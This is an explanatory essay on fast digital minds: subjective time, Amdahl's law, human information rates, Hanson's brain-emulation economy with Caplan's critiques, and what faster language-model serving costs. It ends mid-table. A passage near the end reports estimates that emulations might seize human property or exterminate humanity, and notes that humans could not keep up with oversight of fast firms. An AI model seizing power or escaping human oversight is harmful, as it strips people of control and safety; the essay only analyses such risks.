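# Fast digital minds, subjective time and the economics of human information processing

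## What it means for a mind to run faster, and how fast people process information

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of in a brain. The term covers hypothetical systems, especially emulations, which would be computer copies of particular human brains that think as the originals did. Used loosely, it also covers existing language models. Electronic circuits can pass signals millions of times faster than nerve cells do, so writers have long supposed that a digital mind could think much faster than a person and fit years of thought into a day. The economic value of those years may be limited, because a mind that finishes its thinking in a minute may still have to wait a week for an experiment, a delivery or a signature, and the people it works for can only read so much.

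### The speed-up factor and subjective time

The speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster than a human a mind does the same thinking. Subjective time measures the mind's steps of thought by how long a human would need to take them. It equals wall-clock time, the time an ordinary clock measures, multiplied by k.

| Speed-up factor k | One second holds | A ten-minute wait for a human reply lasts | One day holds |
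|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 7 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 19 years | 2,700 years |

Most people would consider a reply from a colleague prompt if it came in ten minutes, but a mind at k = 1,000 would experience that wait as about a week. At k = 1,000,000, a one-second pause in a telephone call would feel like about eleven and a half days.

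For an emulation, k is the simulated time divided by the wall-clock time, because the computer goes through the same steps as the brain it copies. A mind with a different design shares no such steps with a human. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises a version of this problem in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), where he doubts that the volume of conscious thought has any natural unit. Psychologists measure human working memory in chunks, which are pieces of information, such as the number 1492, that a person handles as a single thing, but they still lack an exact definition of a chunk. The more two minds differ, the less sure anyone can be that a common measure exists. A workable substitute is to pick a task and divide the time a competent person needs by the time the machine needs. k then depends on the task as well as the mind, and the same system may be a thousand times faster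 than a person at drafting a letter but only slightly faster at a job where it has to keep starting over.

How long a fast mind's day would feel is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it. Mogensen distinguishes judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, the experience of time passing at some rate. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still been in pain for six. Felt duration is harder to define, particularly for a mind that always runs at k = 1,000, because such a mind has no slower normal day to compare with the present one.

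Two theories try to explain what it is for time to feel slower or an event to feel longer. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips hold that time feels slow when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events, which fits reports from car crash survivors. Carla Merino-Rajme holds that experience comes in discrete frames, and that an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Mogensen finds both theories plausible but argues that neither implies a pain is worse just because it feels longer. On the first theory, for example, the speed of a person's thoughts during a pain seems irrelevant to how bad the pain is.

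The usual objection to measuring pain by clock time is that a sufferer cannot tell when a computer runs the same simulated pain twice as fast, so it is odd to say that the pain is now half as bad. Mogensen replies that a one-second pain and a two-second pain could match instant for instant, so the sufferer could not tell those apart either, yet the two-second pain would still be worse. People who think that experience consists of computational steps will reject the comparison, because for them the one-second and two-second simulations contain the same amount of pain.

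Anyone deciding how much weight to give a fast mind's suffering needs to know whether and how it experiences time. For the economics, the number of steps per second is enough. A mind at k = 1,000 finishes in a day a proof that takes 2.7 years of human thought, whether those years feel long, feel short or feel like nothing because the machine has no experiences.

### Serial work, parallel work and Amdahl's law

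Running a mind faster and running more copies of it both get more thinking done in a day. A thousand copies at human speed and a single mind at k = 1,000 get through the same number of steps, but they suit different work. Both speed up parallel work, which can be divided among many workers. For example, the copies can share out a thousand job applications, and the fast mind can read them one after another. Only the fast mind speeds up serial work, such as a long proof, in which each step needs the result of the step before. A thousand copies working on the proof would have no better latency (the wall-clock delay between a request and its answer) than one copy.

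Human thought is largely serial. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although examining them all together would be a powerful advantage. People given two competing tasks are also delayed in starting the second. Copies of a human mind would presumably think serially too, which is a reason to want them to be fast as well as numerous.

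Few jobs consist of thinking alone, however. Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

S is the speed-up of the whole job, and p is the share of the original wall-clock time that the faster mind can shorten. If the job originally took one unit of time, the part that can't be shortened still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/k. S is the old time, 1, divided by the new time, (1 − p) + p/k.

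If a 100-hour project consists of 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting for other people, p = 0.9. At k = 10, the thinking takes 9 hours and the whole project takes 19, so S is 5.3. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes about five minutes and the project a little over 10 hours, so S is 9.9. No value of k can raise S above 10, because the 10 hours of waiting remain. The first tenfold increase in speed saves 81 hours, and the further hundredfold increase saves only about nine. In subjective time, the mind at k = 1,000 works on this project for 90 hours and waits for about 417 days.

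Once k is large, shortening the wait speeds up the project far more than thinking faster does. If the same people answered in one hour instead of ten, the project at k = 1,000 would take about an hour and five minutes, roughly 92 times faster than it originally was.

The main weakness of Amdahl's law as a forecast is that it assumes people will keep doing the same job in the same way. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people who get faster machines tend to take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner, which raises p. They may also redesign the job around the slow step, for example by running a simulation instead of an experiment.

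### How fast people read, speak and act

In much of the work that a digital mind might do, the slow step is a person reading, replying or approving. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies found that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Language models read and write text in tokens of about three quarters of a word each, so a round figure of 250 words a minute is about 333 tokens a minute, or 5.6 a second. Someone who read at that pace for eight hours without a break would get through about 160,000 tokens.

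Zheng and Meister calculate a higher reading rate from eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 characters a second, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute at five characters a word. That calculation leaves out the time spent moving between spots and rereading, so the stopwatch studies are a better guide to reading speed in an office. Skimming reaches about 700 words a minute, but comprehension falls.

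Comparing speech across languages requires a unit other than the word, because a word in one language may carry more information than a word in another. Researchers can use the bit, which is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) recorded people reading aloud in 17 languages and multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. The rates were similar across languages, at around 39 bits a second, because speakers of languages with more information per syllable say fewer syllables per second.

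Zheng and Meister, who are neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, extended this kind of accounting to human behaviour in general and concluded that it runs at about 10 bits a second. Their method starts from a task. The task determines which differences between actions matter: a different key changes the text, and a slightly harder press on the same key does not. They then calculate

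I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of how uncertain an observer would be about the next one. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains if the observer knows the task and everything that has happened so far. It counts as noise and is zero for someone who makes no mistakes. Dividing I by the time taken gives a rate.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
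|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute, 5 characters a word, 1 bit a character | 10 |
| Listening to narration | 160 words a minute, on the same basis | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit a character | 28–45 |

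The value of one bit per character in the first row comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who showed in 1951 how predictable English text is. The cube and card examples avoid the objection that typing measures the fingers and not the mind, because during the timed part the competitor only looks. Laboratory experiments give similar rates. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how W. E. Hick varied the number of options in a choice task in 1952 and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number, which implies a constant rate of information gain. The rate is about 5 bits a second in Hick's data and in later repetitions.

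The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 to 50. Much depends on how fully the calculation discounts predictability. Ordinary speech carries 13 bits a second by Shannon's method and 39 by Coupé's, though Zheng and Meister note that the higher figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. The estimate also relies on champions and experts. The Finnish study behind the typing estimate found that its 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the same arithmetic, that is only about 4 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a similar rate for pointing with a mouse, 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second.

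Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the same newspaper that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks. His objection is serious for neuroscience but matters little for economics, because work such as reviewing a contract doesn't rely on the sense of balance.

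It is unclear whether thought runs faster than the behaviour it produces. Zheng and Meister call the belief that it does an illusion. They suggest that because a person could do any of a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though all of them were going on at once. Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, noting that the measurements all come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task. They don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans, whose size nobody has measured. If such a stream exists, 10 bits a second understates human thinking, but it is still a fair estimate of how much information other people or machines can get from a person in a second.

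Elon Musk has said that one purpose of his company Neuralink, which makes brain–computer interfaces, is to widen that channel. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well. Current devices are slower than that. In 2023 an implant decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which is a great gain for someone who cannot speak but about half the pace of the expert typist. In the comparison with the mouse, the Brainfingers interface reached less than half a bit per second. Jiang expects better electrodes to bring real improvements until the user becomes the limit, because the user still has to pick out which of the decoded signals they mean. For example, a device may well detect a word that someone considered and decided not to say.

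A more important limitation for work is that bits don't measure how much effort a message takes to produce or how much depends on it. *Information Theory and Cognition* makes the general point that information theory deals with whole ensembles of possible messages, while cognition deals with the particular message. A manager's yes or no carries at most one bit, but it may take an afternoon of reading to produce, and a great deal of money may depend on it. The reading speed of 250 words a minute is therefore more useful than the behavioural rate of 10 bits a second for estimating how long people will delay a fast machine.

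### Attention, and what speed can be worth

Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. When information becomes abundant, attention becomes scarce, and an organisation has to decide how to allocate it. Simon added that a computer reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on to them.

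A fast mind can fail that test badly. Suppose a mind at k = 1,000 writes at the pace of a human narrator, 160 words a minute by its own clock. That is 160,000 words a minute in wall-clock time, and 640 people reading without a break would just keep up. The same mind, running at the same speed, could pass the test by reading those 160,000 words itself and handing over a paragraph, which would put far less load on the people around it.

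Anders Sandberg's *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2018), an essay on the economics and risks of faster computation, lists several ways buyers could benefit from speed. The most obvious is that the same mind gets more work done in a day, which is useful as long as somebody wants the extra work. Speed also frees time for whoever was waiting for the result or doing the job by hand.

A third kind of value comes from finishing earlier. A weather forecast is worthless once the day it predicts has passed, and in a race for a patent, a lead of one day can be worth as much as a lead of a year. This value depends more on deadlines and rivals than on the amount of thinking done, and much of it can vanish if rivals speed up too. Lastly, speed allows more frequent feedback. A controller that senses and corrects a thousand times a second can steady a machine that would topple if corrected only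 once a second, however good each correction was. In such tasks, a faster mind can do things that a slower one could not do even with unlimited time.

Any estimate of these gains depends on three assumptions. Emulations, deployed language models, games, scientific research, AI laboratories, financial markets, offices and whole economies each test at least one of them. The first is that compute makes speed affordable. A mind at k = 1,000 takes as many steps in a day as a thousand such minds at human speed, so it needs at least as much computation and possibly more expensive hardware. The second is that faster thinking keeps producing gains, so that the thousandth hour spent on a problem still adds something worth paying for. The third is about whether human attention stays necessary. If it does, the time a person takes to read at 5.6 tokens a second belongs to 1 − p in Amdahl's law, the share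 of the work that doesn't speed up, and it limits the gain however large k is. If machines can proceed without anyone reading their work, that limit no longer applies.

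## An economy of brain emulations that buy their speed

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the fullest economic account of minds that choose how fast to run. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that engineers will one day be able to build brain emulations, which he calls ems, and copy them cheaply. He applies standard economics and engineering to a competitive, lightly regulated economy in which ems do almost all the work. He also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so employers will need ems. Progress in language models since 2016 has made that assumption less likely to hold, but much of what he says about speed would apply to any mind that runs on parallel hardware.

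### What an em pays for speed

A brain's many billions of neurons work at the same time, and each is slow by electronic standards, so a computer can divide the job of simulating them among many processors. To run an em twice as fast, its operator rents twice as many processors and gives each one half as many neurons to simulate. The em then costs twice as much per hour of real time but experiences twice as many subjective hours, so each subjective hour costs the same as before. Hanson expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and perhaps beyond.

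The chapter *Scales* calls the upper end of this range the "top cheap" speed and estimates it in two ways. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or one million to 300 million times faster. If signal delay limits an em's speed, this ratio is the largest possible speed-up for a brain-sized computer. For a computer a thousand times wider, which would fill a large hall, the largest possible speed-up would be only 1,000 to 300,000 times.

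The other estimate is based on computation. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute whether a neuron fires using 10,000 of those circuit cycles, the em would run about a million times faster than a brain. The figure of 10,000 cycles is an assumption. Expensive energy or cooling would lower the top cheap speed, according to the chapter.

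Above that speed, each further 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, until at some point, perhaps a billion times human speed, no amount of money buys any more. Once every neuron has its own processor, for example, extra processors have little to do, and the only way to go faster is to run each processor faster. That wastes energy. Hanson expects ems to use adiabatic hardware, a design that loses less energy per operation the more slowly it switches. In simplified form,

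cost per operation = r/f + ef

Here f is the number of operations a processor does per second, r is its rent per second, and ef is the cost of energy and cooling for one operation. The total is lowest when the rent per operation, r/f, equals ef, which matches Hanson's estimate that ems spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. Doubling f from that point raises the cost of each thought by 25%, and raising it tenfold makes each thought five times as expensive.

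Hanson's ems can get most of their speed by adding processors that run at the efficient rate, so an em at k = 1,000 need not cost far more than a thousand ems at human speed. A common objection to his model is that it must, because fast processors are inefficient. The formula shows why that would be true if the em got its speed from a faster clock instead.

Communication between the processors is a more serious problem. If every processor needed data from the whole brain at each step, a thousand times as many processors would mean a thousand times as much traffic per simulated second, and the network would soon be the bottleneck. But nerve signals travel slowly, so a processor that simulates a small cube of brain mostly needs data from the six adjacent cubes. Cutting the brain into a thousand times as many cubes increases the total area between them only tenfold, so traffic per simulated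 second also rises about tenfold. Cost would then rise somewhat faster than speed. How much faster depends on details of brain architecture that nobody knows yet.

Memory sets the limit at the slow end. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the calculation, for which she helped to supply estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity. An em that runs at half speed needs half as much computing, but it needs the same amount of memory to store its mind. Its running cost is therefore roughly

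ck + m

where c is the cost of computing at human speed and m is the cost of memory. Slowing down saves money as long as ck is the larger part. Once k falls below m/c, most of the bill is for memory, and slowing down further saves little. From the prices of the time, Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

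The estimate assumes that computing and memory keep getting cheaper at similar rates, and its range spans a factor of a hundred million. Even the highest figure implies that memory makes up only about a millionth of the cost of an em at human speed. An em that can no longer compete for work can therefore retire very cheaply by slowing down a thousandfold, which cuts its bill to about a thousandth.

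### Why an em would choose one speed over another

If an hour of thought costs the same at any speed, a small advantage is enough to determine which speed an em should run at. Hanson discusses seven factors that affect this choice.

Some ems control physical things, and they need to react about as quickly as those things move. Parts of the human body swing and spring back in a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar. Smaller bodies move faster, so they suit faster minds. Hanson calculates that an em at k = 1,000, which he calls a kilo-em, would feel natural controlling a body about a millimetre tall, although gravity would seem weak and the wind strong. In a later blog post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he suggests that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work.

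Most of the others would work in virtual offices, where the length of a signal's journey matters more than the size of a body. Kilo-ems can talk naturally if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light makes the round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, or about as long as a quick human reaction. Both limits shrink in proportion as speed rises:

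| Speed-up factor k | Height of a matching body | Greatest distance for natural conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 metres | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | 1.7 millimetres | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 micrometres | 15 metres |

An em at k = 1,000,000 could have a normal conversation only with ems in the same building, and its matching body would be the size of a bacterium.

Ems that often talk to one another would also want to run at the same speed, so they would cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. Cities might divide into districts by speed. Ems that deal mostly with people would stay near human speed.

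The remaining factors all favour running faster. A project that takes a large part of the economy's doubling time may be out of date when it is finished, and a project in a race may lose to a rival, so both are worth speeding up if thinking is the bottleneck. In a negotiation, the faster em can out-think the other. One fast em can also do two connected jobs that would otherwise need two ems and regular meetings to coordinate, although it will probably be less skilled at one of them and will lose some time switching. Hanson thinks a single very fast em might write all of a large, intricate piece of software, and might spend its whole subjective life on it.

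An em can also rest at high speed to get back to work sooner. Suppose it works for 12 hours of its subjective day at k = 1,000 and spends the other 12 at k = 8,000. The time off then takes up a ninth of the wall-clock day instead of half. Resting at the higher speed costs no more, because the em still pays for 12 hours of experience.

Fast ems would find their computers slow, however. A program that takes a minute to run would keep a kilo-em waiting for almost 17 subjective hours. An em can pay for more processors to speed up software that divides its work among them, but serial software can't run faster than the hardware allows, so Hanson expects ems to use much less of it. A software developer who runs a thousand times faster may need to change tools to benefit much from the speed.

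### One boss in place of twenty-one

The clearest example of speed replacing coordination is a firm with 256 workers where each manager supervises four people. The firm needs 64 team leaders, 16 managers to supervise them, four to supervise those managers, and a chief executive. Hanson proposes to replace the 21 managers above the team leaders with a single boss who runs at 21 times the workers' speed.

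| | 21 managers at human speed | One boss at k = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the firm, including the workers | 5 | 3 |
| Managers who relay a message between team leaders in different branches | 5 | 1 |
| Hours of higher management the firm pays for in each hour | 21 | 21 |

The last row shows that the firm pays for 21 hours of higher management's thinking time either way, so if cost is proportional to speed, the bill is the same. The firm benefits by removing layers of management and the misunderstandings that come with them. A team leader's report now reaches the boss without being summarized twice along the way, and the boss knows what every other leader said.

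To meet with the boss, a team leader can temporarily move to hardware that runs at the boss's speed. A one-hour meeting then takes less than three minutes of the leader's day, and the boss can see all 64 leaders in about three hours. For the boss, that is 64 hours of meetings, more than a working week.

This arrangement is limited because the boss is a copy of a human. At k = 21 the boss has time for 64 teams but must keep track of them all with the same memory as before. The boss also ages 21 subjective years in every calendar year. If an em's useful career lasts about a subjective century, which MIT IDE reports as Hanson's estimate, the firm needs a new chief in about five years. It could restart an archived younger copy, but that copy would have to learn most of the firm's recent history.

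A firm could speed up everyone instead of only the boss. With 16 workers, four team leaders and a boss, all at 16 times human speed, it would do roughly the same work with far fewer people to coordinate. This works where the work is interchangeable, but not where the firm needs 256 different specialists, say to translate a book into 256 languages, or needs people in 256 places at once. The smaller firm would also need less memory, but memory is such a tiny part of the cost that the saving hardly matters.

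Hanson answered that faster ems have to be closer together, so they compete for expensive space in city centres. He added that most tasks need to be done by a particular time, and that finishing much earlier brings only a small reward.

An em could avoid the expensive space by running fast most of the time and slowing down only for meetings with distant colleagues. Hanson accepts that minds can change speed by moving to other hardware, but he expects hardware to be specialised for particular speeds and each task to require talking to particular people. The plan works less well the more time the em spends talking. Suppose it works alone at k = 8,000 and holds meetings at k = 1,000. If meetings take up 10% of its subjective time, its average speed is about 4,700. If they take up half, the average is below 1,800, so even with constant switching the em is less than twice as fast as its colleagues.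 The objection is therefore strong for ems that mostly work alone and weak for managers. Hanson himself expects that the very fastest ems would often live on the edges of cities.

### Where the typical speed and the growth rate come from

Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. The chapter *Variations* puts the common speed within a factor of four of that, between 250 and 4,000. The figure depends on his estimate that the economy doubles every month. Jobs may change a great deal in that time, and an em wants its early training to stay useful for its whole career. At 1,000 times human speed, an em lives through 83 subjective years in a month, which is about one long career. If it ran much slower, its job would change before it retired. Signal delays would keep much faster ems from talking naturally across a city. *Variations* predicts that the typical speed will slowly fall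 as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

Hanson bases the doubling time on two arguments. The first is about how quickly factories can copy themselves. He cites 3D printers that can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. The second is that growth became more than fifty times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. Hanson settles on one month and expects the em era to last only a year or two, long enough for 12 to 24 doublings.

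Speed contributes very little to this growth. Hanson lists as a myth the idea that fast minds would greatly increase growth. An hour of thought costs about the same at any speed, so running ems faster doesn't give the economy more thought per dollar. Growth accelerates mainly because factories can make workers. In today's economy, each additional machine adds less than the last because the number of people who can operate machines grows slowly. Hanson writes in *Em Scale Economies* that ems avoid these diminishing returns because labour can grow as fast as capital.

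Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, disputes the growth estimate in a review on Econlib. He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy down, and that zoning rules alone might be enough to do so. Natural resources and good locations would run short, and humans would have to do any essential tasks that ems did badly, working at normal human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's current growth rate.

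In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles may have delayed those eras but didn't prevent them, he wrote, and a city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that bigger and faster changes run into more bottlenecks, so monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of them. Even if ems existed, he would consider one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling generous.

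Caplan's objection is convincing against the one-month figure. The printer calculation includes the time the machines need but not the time needed to open a mine, connect a power station or settle a land dispute. If a power station took two years to plan and build, the economy would have to double 24 times, growing about 17 million times larger, before the station produced any power. Nearly every slow step would have to disappear, and Hanson agrees that an em economy would have to cut many of the delays that people now tolerate. The historical argument is weak because it relies on only two earlier jumps, but those jumps still make odds of one in a million look far too low. Caplan gives no calculation for his much lower estimate.

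The typical em speed depends on which growth forecast is right. If ems only doubled a world growth rate of 3% a year, the economy would double about every 12 years, and an em running at k = 8 could fit a century-long career into that time. Races, negotiations and the advantages of fast bosses would still give some ems a reason to run at k = 1,000, but a worker who only wanted to keep its skills current would not need that speed.

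Caplan's other main criticism is about which people would become ems. He expects employers to copy the most docile and hard-working people and treat the copies as slaves. He points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked very effectively under threat of death. Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, and that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for routine physical work. Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit.

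To find out how much of the book depended on this, Caplan checked five random pages of it in *Hanson's Predictions* and judged Hanson about 80% wrong. Hanson put the figure at 63% based on the same comments, and attributed half of the disagreements to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Most of the argument about speed holds whether or not ems are docile, because signals take just as long to reach them. However, an em that never wanted leisure would have less reason to speed it up.

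### People at ordinary speed

Hanson's economy hardly needs humans, so they don't slow it down. Ems do the research, management and manufacturing, and they approve each other's work. Few humans can earn wages, except by serving other humans directly. As a group, humans may still be very rich, because they owned everything the em economy grew from. Hanson hopes they can live on their investments, as retirees do now. Humans without investments, charity or government support would probably starve.

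People can still telephone ems or meet them in virtual reality, but only at human speed. Someone who takes a two-week holiday comes back to kilo-ems that have lived through 38 years. According to a passage Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, people can watch recordings of selected events in the fast world but can't take part in them. People's share of total wealth shrinks over time, because they invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of their income.

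Caplan thinks this understates the position of people. He argues that a chief executive participates in a firm without following every detail of it. He also expects people to own the ems and keep all of the wealth. But a shareholder today can read an annual report before the next one comes out. If a kilo-em firm published a report every subjective year, a human owner would receive one about every nine hours. Owners could let other ems read the reports, but then their control would depend on how far they could trust those ems.

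Caplan also doubts that humans would be safe in Hanson's version of the future, where ems are not slaves. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single calendar year would be about 40%, because ems live through millennia in that time. That requires about a hundred generations a year, but at k = 1,000 a year holds about 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives 18%. Both figures depend on the risk being independent in each generation, which it may well not be. An em society that had respected human property for centuries might have built its laws and finances around those property rights, making seizure less likely.

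In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says he was offering a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, that ems would leave people's property alone. He thinks they might do so if they and humans depended on the same legal and financial systems, but he says little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, and Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

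## What speed costs when language models are served

Hanson expected an em's cost to rise in proportion to its speed, so an hour of thought would cost the same at any speed. Nobody can test that on ems, but several companies now sell the same language model at two or more speeds. Their price lists show that extra speed costs more than Hanson's rule implies, in large part because of how these models produce text.

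### Why a faster answer costs more

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose a token, the computer passes the text so far through the model's layers, which are successive stages of calculation, and gets a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each pass needs the token chosen in the previous one, so the passes can't run at the same time. Reading a prompt is much faster, because the computer already has all the tokens and can process them together.

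Each pass uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. The part of the chip that does the arithmetic has no room to store them, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every token. For a single chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch, gives the time per token as

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

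The first term is the time needed to read the weights, where N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and B is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second. The second is the time needed to do the arithmetic, where b is the number of users the chip serves at once and C is the number of operations it performs per second. Only the longer time counts, because the chip can read and calculate simultaneously.

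Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. If they are stored at one byte each on Nvidia's H100 chip, which reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, reading them all takes 21 milliseconds. The chip has to do this for every token, so the model can write at most 47 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time while the weights load from memory. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and serves one person, a million tokens cost about $12.

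Batching avoids most of this waste, because the chip reads the weights once and applies them to many users' texts. By the formula, about 300 users could share each read and still get 47 tokens a second each, and a million tokens would then cost about four cents. Beyond 300 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so each additional user slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

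In practice, users start to slow each other down well before that. For every new token, the chip has to read the intermediate results it has stored for that user's text. These results grow with the length of the text, and users can't share them. Many recent models also use only some of their weights for any one token. Different users' tokens need different weights, so the chip has to read more weights for a larger batch.

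To write faster than one chip allows, a provider can split the weights over several chips that each read a share. The chips then have to combine their results four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which means 320 exchanges per token, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil's simplified formula for n chips and L layers, with the exchange time in microseconds, is

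time per token = pN/(nB) + 4L × 2(√n − 1)

The table applies it to Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight.

| Chips | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Exchanging results (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 232 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |

Going from two chips to four nearly doubles the speed, but going from 16 to 32 adds only 6%, and the model generates text more slowly with 64 chips than with 16. Hanson's ems would have less of this problem, because their processors mostly exchange data with neighbouring ones.

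According to this formula, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil thinks this is unrealistic because the formula ignores the amount of data the chips exchange. That amount grows with the number of users served at once, so a fast service needs small batches, which spread the cost of reading the weights over fewer users.

In Erdil's full model, a setup that balances speed and cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from Meta, uses eight chips to serve 58 users at 61 tokens a second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The top speed is 122 tokens a second, which takes 48 chips working for a single user. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $219 per million tokens, so doubling the speed makes each token more than 160 times as expensive. A real provider would spend far less per token by stopping short of the top speed and sharing the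 chips among more users.

Some techniques increase speed at less expense. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Each token's probability stays the same as if the large model had written alone. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B writes about twice as fast for the same cost per token if it accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. The method works because the large model can check drafted tokens in parallel, as it does when reading a prompt.

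A provider can also gain speed by using a smaller model, though it will usually be less capable. The shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with a quarter of the weights can write about twice as fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a smaller version of the company's coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second.

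Codex-Spark runs on chips from Cerebras, each made from a whole silicon wafer. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that these chips use SRAM, which is much faster to read than the memory in Nvidia's chips but takes up more space and costs more per gigabyte. Six months later, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reported that Cerebras hardware was running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second. That is at least three times the highest speed Erdil calculated for any large model on H100s. Ordinary graphics chips still produce the cheapest tokens for general use, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ruilt met GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Nvidia in voor Cerebras*.

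### What providers charge for speed

Providers charge by the token. If the hourly cost of a service were proportional to its speed, a fast service would charge the same price per token as a slow one, because it would sell more tokens per hour. Any higher price per token for a faster service is therefore a premium for speed.

When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model generated output 2.5 times faster for six times the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the price of a million output tokens as $150, compared with $25 at standard speed. A few months later, fast mode for Opus 4.8 offered the same speed-up for twice the standard price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists it at $50 per million output tokens, and *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* gives the standard price as $25.

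OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also describes a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* lists it at double the standard price. OpenAI's faster tier, Ultrafast, began as a limited preview with no public price. In September 2026, the company extended it to a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) reports that with Ultrafast the model writes up to eight times faster in OpenAI's coding tool, at up to 350 tokens a second, for six times the standard price.

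The table shows the hourly cost, under each of these offers, of one copy of the model that writes without a break. Speed and hourly cost are given as multiples of those of the standard service.

| Service | Speed | Price per token | Cost per hour | Cost of each extra unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional cost, at any speed k | k | 1 | k | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 9.3 |
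| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 |
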